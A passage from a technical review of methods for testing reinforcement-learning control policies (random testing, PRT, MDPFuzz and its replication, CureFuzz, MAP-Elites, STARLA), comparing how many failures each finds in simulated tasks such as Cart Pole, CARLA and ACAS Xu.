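The failure rate also depends on how often the robot begins in each starting state. With four equally likely starts, the robot falls in 25.5 percent of tests. If real deliveries begin at the usual start 99.9 percent of the time and on the side path 0.1 percent of the time, it falls in about 1.1 percent of deliveries. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a correction in which the tester divides the situations into classes, estimates how often each class will occur in use, and weights the test results by those estimates. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates, and perhaps nobody knows how often a robot will be on the side path.

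### Sampling the hard cases first

Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), keeps the simplicity of random testing but chooses the starting states more deliberately. It assumes that a policy is more likely to fail when its task is harder, and that a person can often tell from the task's definition which starting states are hard. PRT therefore needs no earlier test runs or reward data. In Cart Pole, for example, a cart that begins far from the center with a tilted, moving pole is harder to control than one that begins almost at rest.

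A hard start doesn't always produce a failure, and a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. PRT therefore also spreads its tests across the whole range of starting states. It builds each new test one variable at a time:

1. It finds the widest gap between earlier tests along each variable and picks the variable with the widest gap relative to its range.
2. It places the new value in or near the middle of that gap, or near the end of the range if the gap lies there.
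3. It keeps only the earlier tests that are close to the new value, and repeats the process for the remaining variables.

This procedure favors the ends of each range. If earlier tests lie at 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a new test at 0.55 would be 0.25 from its neighbors, but a test at 0 would be 0.3 from the nearest one, so PRT tests 0 first. This suits Cart Pole, where the hardest starts are at the extremes. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is in the valley with no speed. Lin and colleagues therefore rearrange the range so that tests meant for the ends land in the middle.

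They compared PRT with random testing on four tasks, using policies that failed in fewer than one percent of random tests. In Humanoid, a simulated robot whose starting state has 47 variables has to walk without falling. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Hardest starts | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | PRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
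| Cart Pole | extremes of position, angle and speed | 226 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | strongest initial push | 164 | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | in the valley, at rest | 56 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Humanoid | largest deviations from the standing pose | 112 | 1,261 | 525 |

PRT cut the number of tests by 58 to 87 percent, but the Humanoid figure is probably too high. The Humanoid policy failed 112 times in 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, and the measured 1,261 seems to be high by chance. Against 893, the saving is about 41 percent. The same adjustment makes little difference in the other three tasks.

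PRT also needed fewer tests than the two fuzzers and two other methods in the comparison, except in Mountain Car, where the fuzzer MDPFuzz needed fewer, finding a failure after 96 tests on average. The reward guided MDPFuzz toward the failures, which were clustered to the right of the valley's lowest point, while PRT's hint was slightly inaccurate. PRT still took less time, 2.2 seconds against 4.7, because it does less computation per test. In Humanoid, PRT's advantage over two of the methods could be due to chance.

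Lin and colleagues measured diversity with an entropy score, which rises as tests spread more evenly over the starting states. PRT scored highest in all four tasks, and random testing usually came second. Random points tend to form clumps and leave gaps, which PRT avoids. An even spread matters because not all failures lie where a person would expect. Lin and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms on the three smaller tasks and found blocks of failures in the predicted regions across algorithms, but also isolated failures elsewhere.

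A reasonable hint can mislead PRT, as the delivery robot shows. A tester who reads the task description would call the slippery bridge hard and the side path easy, so PRT would test the bridge, where the robot fails one time in a hundred, before the side path, where it fails every time. PRT also loses the statistical guarantee of random testing. Because it favors difficult starts, the share of its tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use, and the 3/n rule does not apply when no test fails.

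### Resets, replay and Gimitest

A simulator makes testing on this scale possible because it can often run faster than real time, the tester can reset it after each run, and a simulated robot can fall a thousand times without damage. If all the simulator's random events come from one seed, the tester can also replay a failed run exactly and study it step by step.

Many RL simulators offer "reset" and "step" functions through a shared interface based on OpenAI Gym, which *Gymnasium* (2024) updates and maintains. Testers often need to choose the starting state, which most of these simulators' interfaces don't directly allow.

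Gimitest, the tool by Gross and colleagues, adds this control without changing the simulator's code. It wraps both functions so that the tester's own code runs before and after each call. During a step, this happens in a fixed order:

1. The tester's code can change the environment and then run a check.
2. The simulator carries out the policy's action.
3. The tester's code can check the result and then change the environment or what the policy observes.

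For the delivery robot, a tester would write one function that moves the robot to the side path after each reset, and another that checks for a fall after each step. A separate logging component records the states, actions and rewards. The policy interacts with the wrapped simulator as usual, so the tester can use the same setup for random testing, guided search or tests with false sensor readings.

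Gross and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a public Lunar Lander policy. They fixed the terrain and varied only the initial push on the spacecraft. In random tests, the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downward and to the right. An evolutionary search and a simplified fuzzer found more tightly clustered failures. They also found in the logs that the policy fired its left engine more often under these two searches but favored the main engine under random testing.

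These demonstrations show that the tool works with several testing methods, but they do not measure whether it saves time or finds more faults. Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limitation when finding a single failure may take hundreds of thousands of episodes. Gross and colleagues have not studied it with separate simulation programs such as CARLA.

### What a simulator hides

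A failure rate measured in simulation may not hold in the real world. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, notes that friction, bending materials, badly calibrated sensors and mechanical wear are all hard to model. RL makes the problem worse because training rewards any behavior that works in the simulator, including behavior that exploits its errors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes how a policy can perform very well in simulation for this reason alone. Tests in the same simulator would count such behavior as success, no matter how many were run.

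*SO-101 Bench* (2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality for robots that handle objects by running the same tasks in both. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The two results disagreed in 67 cases, and in 57 of them the policy succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily. Comparisons between policies did carry over to real hardware, so simulation was more reliable for choosing the better policy than for predicting its success rate.

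The oracle can also pass runs that should fail. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that inserts a part. The simulator may count the insertion as a success because the part reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. More random runs cannot correct this, so the tester has to compare the simulator's verdicts with physical results.

Running the same test in several simulators can expose some of these problems. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators and failed in two of them. Such a disagreement doesn't show which simulator is right, but it is a reason not to rely on the result from just one.

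Testers can also add disturbances to a single simulator. GS and colleagues tested a car policy that had to reach a goal without exceeding a limit on safety violations. It failed in 19.5 percent of runs under ideal conditions. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, scaled to five percent of each sensor's range, the failure rate rose to 74.5 percent. Noise of the same size in its actions made almost no difference. Such tests show which imperfections matter, but they cover only those the tester thought to simulate.

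Simulators can also have randomness that the tester does not control. Fixing the seed should make every run repeatable, but several common simulators still give different results for the same test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names parallel processing as one cause. According to an earlier study cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may be affected, partly because of bugs and the rendering software.

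Uncontrolled randomness can make failures impossible to reproduce, and so harder to study. It also undermines the seed-bug check, which attributes a failure to the policy if another policy succeeds under the same seed. If the seed no longer fixes the random events, the second policy may have succeeded by chance. The tester then has to run both policies many times from the same starting state and compare their failure rates.

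## Fuzzing by mutating starting states

Random testing chooses each starting state independently of earlier results. If a simulated lander barely survives one test, the next test is no more likely to start from a similar state. Fuzzing picks a starting state that looked promising in an earlier run, changes it slightly and runs the policy again.

### The fuzzing loop

The method comes from ordinary software testing. To fuzz an image viewer, a tester starts with a pool of image files, called seed inputs. The fuzzer repeatedly picks a seed input, flips a few bits in a copy to make a mutant, and opens the mutant in the viewer. If the viewer crashes, the fuzzer records the mutant as a failure. If the viewer doesn't crash but runs lines of code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds the mutant to the pool as a new seed input, so later mutants can build on it. Many fuzzers also give each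 seed input an "energy", a number that sets how often the fuzzer picks it.

A policy fuzzer mutates starting states rather than files, and it detects failures by an oracle's verdict rather than a crash. Line coverage is harder to replace, because a neural network usually runs the same code whichever action it chooses. Policy fuzzers differ mainly in what they use instead of line coverage.

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes the first black-box fuzzer for models that make decisions in sequence. Its oracle flags collisions and falls but ignores odd single actions, because flagging every strange action would raise many false alarms. In a CARLA experiment, the researchers ran 1,000 ten-second drives and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. No drive ended in a collision when one frame in 100 was changed, and only 11.5 percent did when half the frames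 were changed, so the driving policy usually recovered from a bad decision.

MDPFuzz also mutates only the starting state. If the fuzzer moved another car halfway through a drive, that car would jump between two frames, and a collision after such a jump might have little relevance to real traffic. As a result, MDPFuzz can miss faults that appear only when something changes during a run. Tappler and colleagues mutate sequences of actions instead.

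### MDPFuzz step by step

MDPFuzz first fills its pool by drawing starting states at random for two hours. It runs the policy from each one and records the total reward. It also computes a sensitivity, which sets how often it will pick that seed input, and a density, which measures how familiar the run looks. It then repeats these steps for 12 hours:

1. It picks a seed input from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
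2. It adds a small random change to make a mutant, and checks that the mutant is a legal starting state.
3. It runs the policy from the mutant and records the total reward and the sequence of states.
4. It computes the density of that sequence.
5. If the run ended in a crash, it adds the mutant to the list of failures.
6. Otherwise it keeps the mutant in the pool if the reward was lower than the seed input's or if the density is below a threshold τ.
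7. It computes the sensitivity of every mutant that it keeps.

The sensitivity compares two runs. If the policy earns r from a starting state and r′ from the same state shifted by a small random amount Δ, then

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the shift. A policy that earns 10 from one state and 7 from a state at a distance of 0.5 has a sensitivity of 6 there. If the pool holds three seed inputs with sensitivities of 1, 3 and 6, MDPFuzz picks them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time. The idea is that a large change in reward marks a place where the policy's behavior is unstable, so further small changes may tip it into failure.

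The estimate is noisy because it uses a single random shift. Suppose a shift moves the delivery robot's starting point one place on its map. From the usual start, the robot earns 0.729 if the bridge doesn't slip. If the shift puts it on the side path, where it always falls and earns nothing, the sensitivity is 0.729. If the shift puts it on the bridge, where it earns 0.81, the sensitivity is 0.081. The same seed input gets nine times as much weight in the first case as in the second.

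The reward condition for keeping a mutant moves the search toward starting states where the policy does badly, on the assumption that a low reward indicates danger. That assumption can fail, because the policy also earns less when it starts farther from the goal. The density condition keeps mutants that led to unfamiliar runs, even if the reward was high, so that the search doesn't settle in one region.

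MDPFuzz adds a crashing mutant to its list of failures but not to the pool. It therefore doesn't search outward from a failure it has just found, although it may reach the same area again from a nearby seed input.

### Measuring how familiar a run is

The density is an estimate of how likely a run is, given the runs that MDPFuzz has already seen. For a run with states s₀, s₁ and so on, the probability of the whole sequence is the probability of s₀ multiplied by the probability of each later state given everything before it. In a Markov decision process, only the present state matters for the next one, so each of these factors reduces to p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ). By the definition of conditional probability, that equals p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ). The density is therefore

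d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),

with one factor for each step of the run.

For the delivery robot, we can get these values from simple frequencies. Suppose the policy has crossed the bridge many times. A run from the bridge to the landing to the goal has density p(bridge) × 0.99 × 1, while a run from the bridge to the skid to the fall has density p(bridge) × 0.01 × 1, which is 99 times lower. If no earlier run has started from the side path, a run from there has density zero and counts as completely new.

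Counting frequencies doesn't work when states are continuous, because no two runs visit exactly the same state. MDPFuzz instead uses two Gaussian mixture models, which approximate a distribution by adding up K bell curves with different centers, widths and weights. One estimates p(sₜ) for single states, and the other estimates p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) for pairs of consecutive states. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues describe each state with 17 numbers and each run has 100 states, so the two models handle vectors of 17 and 34 numbers. A model of whole runs would need to handle vectors of 1,700 numbers.

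When the density of a run falls below τ, MDPFuzz updates both models and keeps the mutant if it didn't crash. In an example from the paper, τ is 0.01 and a run has a density of 0.008. The update raises the density around that run to 0.048, so similar mutants no longer qualify as new. A third parameter, γ, controls how strongly each update changes the models.

Speed was the main reason for this design. Comparing a new run with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds, and with 3,000 it took 157 seconds. The mixture models took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs.

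### The original evaluation

Pang and colleagues tested five systems for 12 hours each and averaged the results of three repetitions. Only three of the systems learned by RL: a driving policy in CARLA, the two-legged robot in BipedalWalker, and the policies in Coop Navi, a game in which three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. A second driving policy learned by imitating an expert. The fifth system, a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, consists of 45 neural networks trained on labeled examples.

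| System | Mutants tested | Crashes found | Crashes per 1,000 mutants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, RL | 3,477 | 162 | 46.5 |
| CARLA, imitation | 3,167 | 88 | 27.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 18.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.84 |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.15 |

The evaluation doesn't compare these counts with random testing over the same 12 hours, so they are hard to interpret. The closest comparison is the initial sampling in CARLA, where two hours of random starts produced one crash for the RL policy. MDPFuzz then found about 27 every two hours. In BipedalWalker the advantage looks much smaller. Kang and colleagues later measured a failure rate of 1.6 percent in 1,000 random tests of a policy trained with the same algorithm, while MDPFuzz's mutants crashed in 1.9 percent of runs. The two policies may not be identical, but the gap is so small that a random baseline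 is essential.

The evaluation compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignores density and keeps mutants only if they lower the reward. The full version found more crashes in every system. In ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. The simpler version then ran out of mutants that lowered the reward and soon stopped, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

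Pang and colleagues state that every mutant was a valid test. In CARLA, this holds in a rather weak sense. The tested car starts at rest, and they argue that it can always avoid a collision, for example by staying put. But a car that never moved would pass every test under the collision oracle. The claim is also hard to extend to other tasks, because many of the tests MDPFuzz generated for Space Invaders may have been unsolvable.

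The failures were still useful for repair. For ACAS Xu, the researchers hand-labeled the frames from crashing runs with actions that would have prevented the collision, then trained the networks further on them. A new 12-hour run of MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before the repair. The average reward on 3,000 randomly chosen starting states was essentially unchanged.

### What the replication found

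Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first tried to reproduce these results with the original code, then wrote the method again from the published algorithm. They found several problems in the original code:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator overwrote the state as the run went on, so the pool filled up with final states, some of them already failures.
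- Also in Coop Navi, the code computed the shifted state for the sensitivity but never started the simulator from it. If the pool had worked correctly, every sensitivity would have been zero.
- In BipedalWalker, about 20 percent of mutations changed nothing.
- The version without density guidance existed only for BipedalWalker. Even there it still computed the densities and then ignored them, which wasted time.

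The code also deliberately departed from the published method. It capped every factor p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) at 1, although a ratio of densities can be larger. With the cap, a density cannot increase as a run gets longer, so long runs tend to look new even when they aren't. The code also updated the models with only some of the states in each run. Pang and colleagues explained this in an email as a compromise between speed and accuracy. They also confirmed that the parameters in the released code differed from those used in the evaluation.

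Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, restored the published parameters and repeated the 12-hour experiments (24 hours for CARLA), adding a version of MDPFuzz that skips the density computation. This simpler fuzzer beat MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi and lost only in CARLA. When Mazouni and Gotlieb left the Coop Navi bugs in, MDPFuzz won there too, as in the original paper. This suggests that the bugs were present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

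Speed is part of the explanation. In every task except CARLA, the simpler fuzzer took less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used a version of the simpler fuzzer that still computed the densities and so lacked this speed advantage. But speed can't be the full explanation, because the simpler fuzzer also tended to find more failures for the same number of tests.

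The rewritten version allowed a cleaner comparison. Mazouni and Gotlieb followed the published algorithm without the cap, gave each method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed time, and added three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, in which a policy picks up and drops off passengers on a grid. They also added random testing, and ran each method five times per task, or three times in CARLA.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. The simpler fuzzer found 175 percent more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu and 33 percent more in CARLA, with no large difference in the other five tasks. MDPFuzz took more than twice as long as the simpler fuzzer in every task except CARLA, where simulation is so slow that the density computation adds little to the total time. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the density guidance is unnecessary, and their evidence is strong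 for this way of measuring novelty. The evidence that the simpler fuzzer also finds more failures than MDPFuzz comes mainly from ACAS Xu and CARLA.

CARLA is also the only task where the two halves of the study had conflicting results. MDPFuzz won with the original code and lost with the rewritten code. The cap on the density factors and the smaller updates could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each result comes from three runs in a simulator whose randomness the researchers could not fully control.

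The study also tested whether poor parameter settings had held MDPFuzz back. Changing τ from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference. Most densities were either close to zero or extremely large, so any threshold in that range divides them in much the same way. Such extremes are expected because each density is a product of hundreds of factors. If a typical factor is 0.5, a run of 100 steps has a density around 10⁻³⁰, and if a typical factor is 2, it is around 10³⁰. Mazouni and Gotlieb then tried 20 combinations of K, the number of bell curves, and γ. Smaller values sometimes did slightly better, but no combination was best across tasks, and none helped enough to justify using the models.

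Lunar Lander was the task in which neither fuzzer beat random testing. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced initial pushes. It failed in about 0.5 percent of them, and the failures clustered, especially among pushes down and to the right. A fuzzer should do well when failures cluster, because a mutant of a failing start is likely to fail too. The researchers did not establish why neither fuzzer did. One possible reason is that crashing mutants never return to the pool, so neither fuzzer could mutate a failing start it had just found.

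The study does not show which part of the simpler fuzzer makes it better than random testing. It could be choosing seed inputs by sensitivity, keeping mutants with lower rewards, or just staying near earlier starting states. The comparison did not include a version that chose seeds without using sensitivity.

### Stopping familiar runs early

In tasks such as CARLA, simulation takes most of the time, so a fuzzer can save more time by shortening runs than by speeding up its own calculations. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, extends MDPFuzz to shorten runs. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, a model trained before fuzzing begins predicts, at fixed points in each run, whether the run's sequence of states will differ enough from earlier ones. If the model predicts that it won't, the fuzzer abandons the run and moves on to another mutant.

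This saves time on runs that would probably repeat known behavior. In the 2026 comparison by Kang and colleagues, SeqDivFuzz stood out for the variety of its crashes rather than their number. But a run can look familiar until just before it fails. When the delivery robot slips on the bridge, its run is identical to every successful crossing up to the skid, so a check at the bridge would stop the run and miss the failure.

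### Generating starting states with a diffusion model

Small random changes are a crude way to make new tests when a starting state has many parts that must fit together, such as the positions of 100 vehicles on a road map. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, generate starting states with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing a little noise at a time. Here the examples are test cases, so the generated starting states should resemble valid ones.

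Because a policy would pass most tests chosen only for realism, Li and colleagues also steer the generator toward tests whose final states differ from those of earlier runs. They report that their method found more varied failures than existing methods on five benchmarks, including driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and that repairing the policies with these failures improved them more.

Every fall of the delivery robot ends in the same state, so a measure based only on the end of a run can't distinguish a slip on the bridge from the wrong turn on the side path. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, make the same objection and add that the generator needs retraining in every iteration, which can take a long time.

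### Curiosity in place of density

He and colleagues' own tool, CureFuzz, keeps the fuzzing loop but replaces the mixture models with two small neural networks. One of them, the target, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, trains during the fuzzing to give the same output as the target. For a state s, the curiosity score is the squared difference between their outputs:

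curiosity(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

The predictor can learn to match the target's output, which has no meaning in itself, only for the kinds of states it has trained on. A large difference therefore means that the fuzzer has encountered few states like this one. CureFuzz averages the score over all states in a run and trains the predictor on them as it goes, so the score of a repeated run gradually falls.

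CureFuzz also changes how the fuzzer picks seed inputs. The energy of a seed input is

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γr′,

where r is the total reward, i is the curiosity score and r′ measures how far apart two runs end when one begins from a slightly changed start. The factors α, β and γ set the balance (this γ has nothing to do with the discount factor or with MDPFuzz's update weight). With all three set to 1, a seed input with a reward of 2, a curiosity of 0.1 and an r′ of 0.5 has an energy of about 1.7. One with a reward of 0, a curiosity of 1 and the same r′ has an energy of about 4.2, so the fuzzer picks it roughly two and a half times as often. CureFuzz adds a mutant to the pool if its reward is lower than its parent's or its curiosity exceeds a threshold.

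He and colleagues tested the same five systems as Pang and colleagues for 12 hours, with five repetitions. They also ran CureFuzz without its curiosity score. The table gives the average number of crashes.

| System | MDPFuzz | Diffusion method | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, RL | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
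| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes in every environment except Coop Navi, where the diffusion method found more than twice as many as CureFuzz. Many of the diffusion method's crashes were collisions between agents that started near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were spread more widely.

Faster computation explains little of the gain, at least in CARLA. CureFuzz cut the fuzzer's own computation per mutant from 0.86 seconds to 0.01 for the RL policy, but Pang and colleagues' 12-hour runs there averaged more than 12 seconds per mutant, so the saving is only about seven percent of the time per mutant.

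He and colleagues measured the variety of crashes by dividing each state variable into 100 intervals and counting the cells of the resulting grid that contained crashes. For the RL policy in CARLA, CureFuzz's crashes fell into 89 cells, compared with 30 for MDPFuzz and 21 for the diffusion method. In ACAS Xu, most crashes were near repeats of others, whichever method found them. CureFuzz's 268 crashes there fell into only 17 cells, and MDPFuzz's 183 fell into nine.

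Removing the curiosity score cut the number of crashes by 44 to 84 percent. This can be consistent with the replication of MDPFuzz, in which novelty guidance was useless, because the replication tested only the mixture models and curiosity may be a better measure of novelty. Curiosity also takes little compute and avoids multiplying hundreds of factors, whose product goes to zero or infinity.

However, the comparison with MDPFuzz is less reliable than it looks in the table. To keep the baseline faithful, He and colleagues used the code that Pang and colleagues had released, which is where Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs. The Coop Navi figure in particular may therefore understate what MDPFuzz can do. CureFuzz took its mutations from the same code, so the empty mutations in BipedalWalker probably affected both tools. The experiment also did not include random testing, and the only fuzzer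 without novelty guidance was CureFuzz's own reduced version, which found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz in four of the five systems. A strong simple baseline might have narrowed the gap.

He et al. also used the crashes CureFuzz found to repair ACAS Xu. Another 12 hours of testing found 55 crashes in the repaired networks, compared with an average of 268 before the repair.

### Keeping the worst case of each kind

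When a tool finds 268 crashes of 17 kinds, an engineer has a lot of sorting to do. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testing should aim for different failures from the beginning. They adapt quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms mostly used to find many different solutions to a problem, such as several ways for a robot to leave a maze.

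The tester chooses two numbers that describe how the policy behaved in a run. For Lunar Lander, these are the horizontal position and the vertical speed when the spacecraft first touches the ground. For Taxi, they are the number of actions before the pickup and the number between the pickup and the drop-off. The algorithm MAP-Elites divides the possible values into a grid, here with 50 × 50 cells, and works as follows:

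1. It runs the policy from randomly chosen starting states and sorts them into cells according to how the policy behaved.
2. It picks a starting state from the grid, mutates it and runs the policy.
3. It finds the cell that matches the new run. If the cell is empty, the new starting state goes in. If not, the one with the lower total reward stays.

Each cell holds the worst result found for one kind of behavior. Unlike MDPFuzz, MAP-Elites leaves starting states in the grid after they cause a failure and mutates them further. The researchers also tried Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and favors starting states that lead to unusual behavior.

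Every method had 5,000 tests per task and ran ten times. The table shows how many more or fewer distinct failures each method found than random testing. The figures for Lunar Lander, and for MAP-Elites in Taxi, are the largest advantages that the researchers report.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | about 0% |
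| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks. Its large lead in Lunar Lander is consistent with the idea that mutating known failures helps a fuzzer, although the experiment doesn't isolate that feature. Novelty Search's results varied a lot between repetitions.

MDPFuzz's result in Taxi conflicts with the replication, where MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing on the same task with the same budget. The two papers appeared in the same year and have the same authors. The conflict may come from different Taxi policies or different ways of counting repeated failures, but neither paper discusses it. This conflict is a reason not to read much into small differences between fuzzers on small tasks.

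The evidence on the variety of failures is mixed. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found up to 189 percent more kinds of failing behavior than random testing, but no method had a clear advantage in the other two tasks. However, when the researchers measured how far apart the final states of the failed runs were, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search did up to 30 percent worse than random testing in Lunar Lander. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. An engineer could count these as many faults or one, depending on whether the bad landing or the final collision matters.

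The choice of the two numbers also affects how many failures the search finds. In BipedalWalker, the researchers tried four pairs, such as the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body. MAP-Elites found at least 11.5 percent more failures than random testing with every pair. Novelty Search's results ranged from 90 percent more failures than random testing to about 20 percent fewer. Novelty Search has no reward to guide it, so its results depend entirely on whether the chosen behavior is related to failure.

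All these runs used a fixed random seed, so each starting state produced one run and landed in one cell of the grid. In a random environment, the same starting state could land in several cells and fail only some of the time. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to random environments by running each test several times. They use the repeated runs to define a general-purpose description of behavior, so the tester doesn't have to choose one for each task. They claim that the extended method finds more varied failures without finding significantly fewer of them, which is a more cautious claim than the 2024 figures would suggest.

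## Search guided by failure predictors and trained adversaries

A fuzzer has to run the policy from a starting state to find out whether it fails there. When each run takes tens of seconds, it is faster to predict which starts will fail and run only those. A policy fails often while it learns, and those failures can indicate where the finished policy is still weak. Uesato and colleagues trained a classifier on a policy's training records, drew many random starts, and ran the ones the classifier rated most likely to fail.

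Later tools replace the random draw with a search. Other methods train an adversary, a second program that interferes with the policy or its surroundings until the policy fails.

### Evolving whole episodes with STARLA

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm to search over episodes rather than starting states. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate episodes and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones.

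STARLA first groups similar states, using the policy's Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. STARLA divides each Q-value by a step size d and rounds up:

φ(s) = (⌈Q(s, a₁)/d⌉, ⌈Q(s, a₂)/d⌉, …).

States with the same list of rounded values form one abstract state. For a delivery robot that has learned the correct values, going forward is worth 0.9 on the landing and 0.81 on the side path, and turning is worth 0 in both places. With d = 0.5, both states become (2, 0), so STARLA treats them as one. The bridge, where turning back is worth about 0.66, becomes (2, 2).

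Each episode then becomes a list of ones and zeros that marks which abstract states it visited. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, learns from these lists to predict whether an episode contains a fault. Its accuracy depends heavily on d. In Cart-Pole, about 250,000 recorded states shrank to 1,035 abstract states at d = 1, and the forest was 97 percent accurate. At d = 0.005 there were 195,073 abstract states and accuracy was 63 percent, slightly below the 65 percent that always predicting "no fault" would achieve. At d = 100 only four abstract states remained and accuracy was 77 percent.

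The search runs for up to ten generations:

1. STARLA runs the policy from random starts to get a first population of 1,500 episodes.
2. It scores each episode on three measures: the total reward, the predicted probability of a fault, and how clearly the policy preferred its chosen actions to the second-best ones. It looks for low rewards, likely faults and narrow preferences.
3. It takes two episodes that pass through the same abstract state and swaps their endings, without running the result.
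4. Occasionally it changes one state in an episode slightly, for example the angle of the pole, and runs the policy from there.
5. It keeps the best episodes on each measure and starts the next generation.

After the last generation, STARLA runs the collected episodes and discards those that the policy does not reproduce. The table compares the number of faulty episodes STARLA finds with the number random testing finds in the same number of runs. STARLA needs 1,500 random episodes, which a tester may already have, so the researchers counted the budget both with and without them.

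| Task | First population | Runs | Random testing | STARLA | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

The differences are statistically significant, but these policies fail often. Random testing found a fault in a third of the Cart-Pole runs and 13 percent of the Mountain Car runs, while the policies in Lin and colleagues' experiments failed in fewer than one percent. The results therefore provide little evidence of how STARLA would perform on a policy that rarely fails. STARLA also took 89 minutes on Cart-Pole, and Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might find more faults in the same time when the simulator is fast.

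### Rules that describe the faults

STARLA's output can be used to derive rules that flag faulty episodes, which can be more useful than a list of failures. The researchers trained decision trees on the faulty episodes it found and an equal number of normal ones, and read each path through a tree as a rule. In Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75 percent (the share of flagged episodes that were faulty) and a median recall of 98.9 percent (the share of faulty episodes that they flagged). In Mountain Car, median precision was 96.25 percent and median recall was 93 percent.

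One Cart-Pole rule flags an episode that visits abstract states 12 and 23 but not state 5. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the policy has to push the cart right, over the edge, to keep the pole up. In state 5, the cart is right of center but still has room to move, and the pole leans only a little, so the policy can still recover.

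This gives an engineer much more information than an episode number does, but it describes the last moments before the fault. The backward search by Jain and colleagues looks for the decision that led to the fault. The rule also depends on a strange oracle that counts leaving the track as a fault but not dropping the pole, so a policy could pass by letting the pole fall.

Such states can also serve as warnings after deployment. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) pairs STARLA with SMARLA, a monitor that groups states by their Q-values as STARLA does and predicts safety violations while the policy runs. The two are paired because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation.

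STARLA's method of confirming faults is a weak point. An episode with a swapped ending may never have happened, so the policy often chooses a different action when STARLA replays it. STARLA then gives the policy the recorded state instead of the real one, and continues if the policy now takes the recorded action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this as a stand-in for noisy sensors, since the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 percent of these cases in Cart-Pole and 99 percent in Mountain Car. But cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. A distance of 0.25 allows an angle of 41 degrees between them, and doubling every value in a state gives a new state at distance zero from the original. Some of the confirmed faults may therefore have happened only because the policy was given a false state.

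### Predicting failures from the training log

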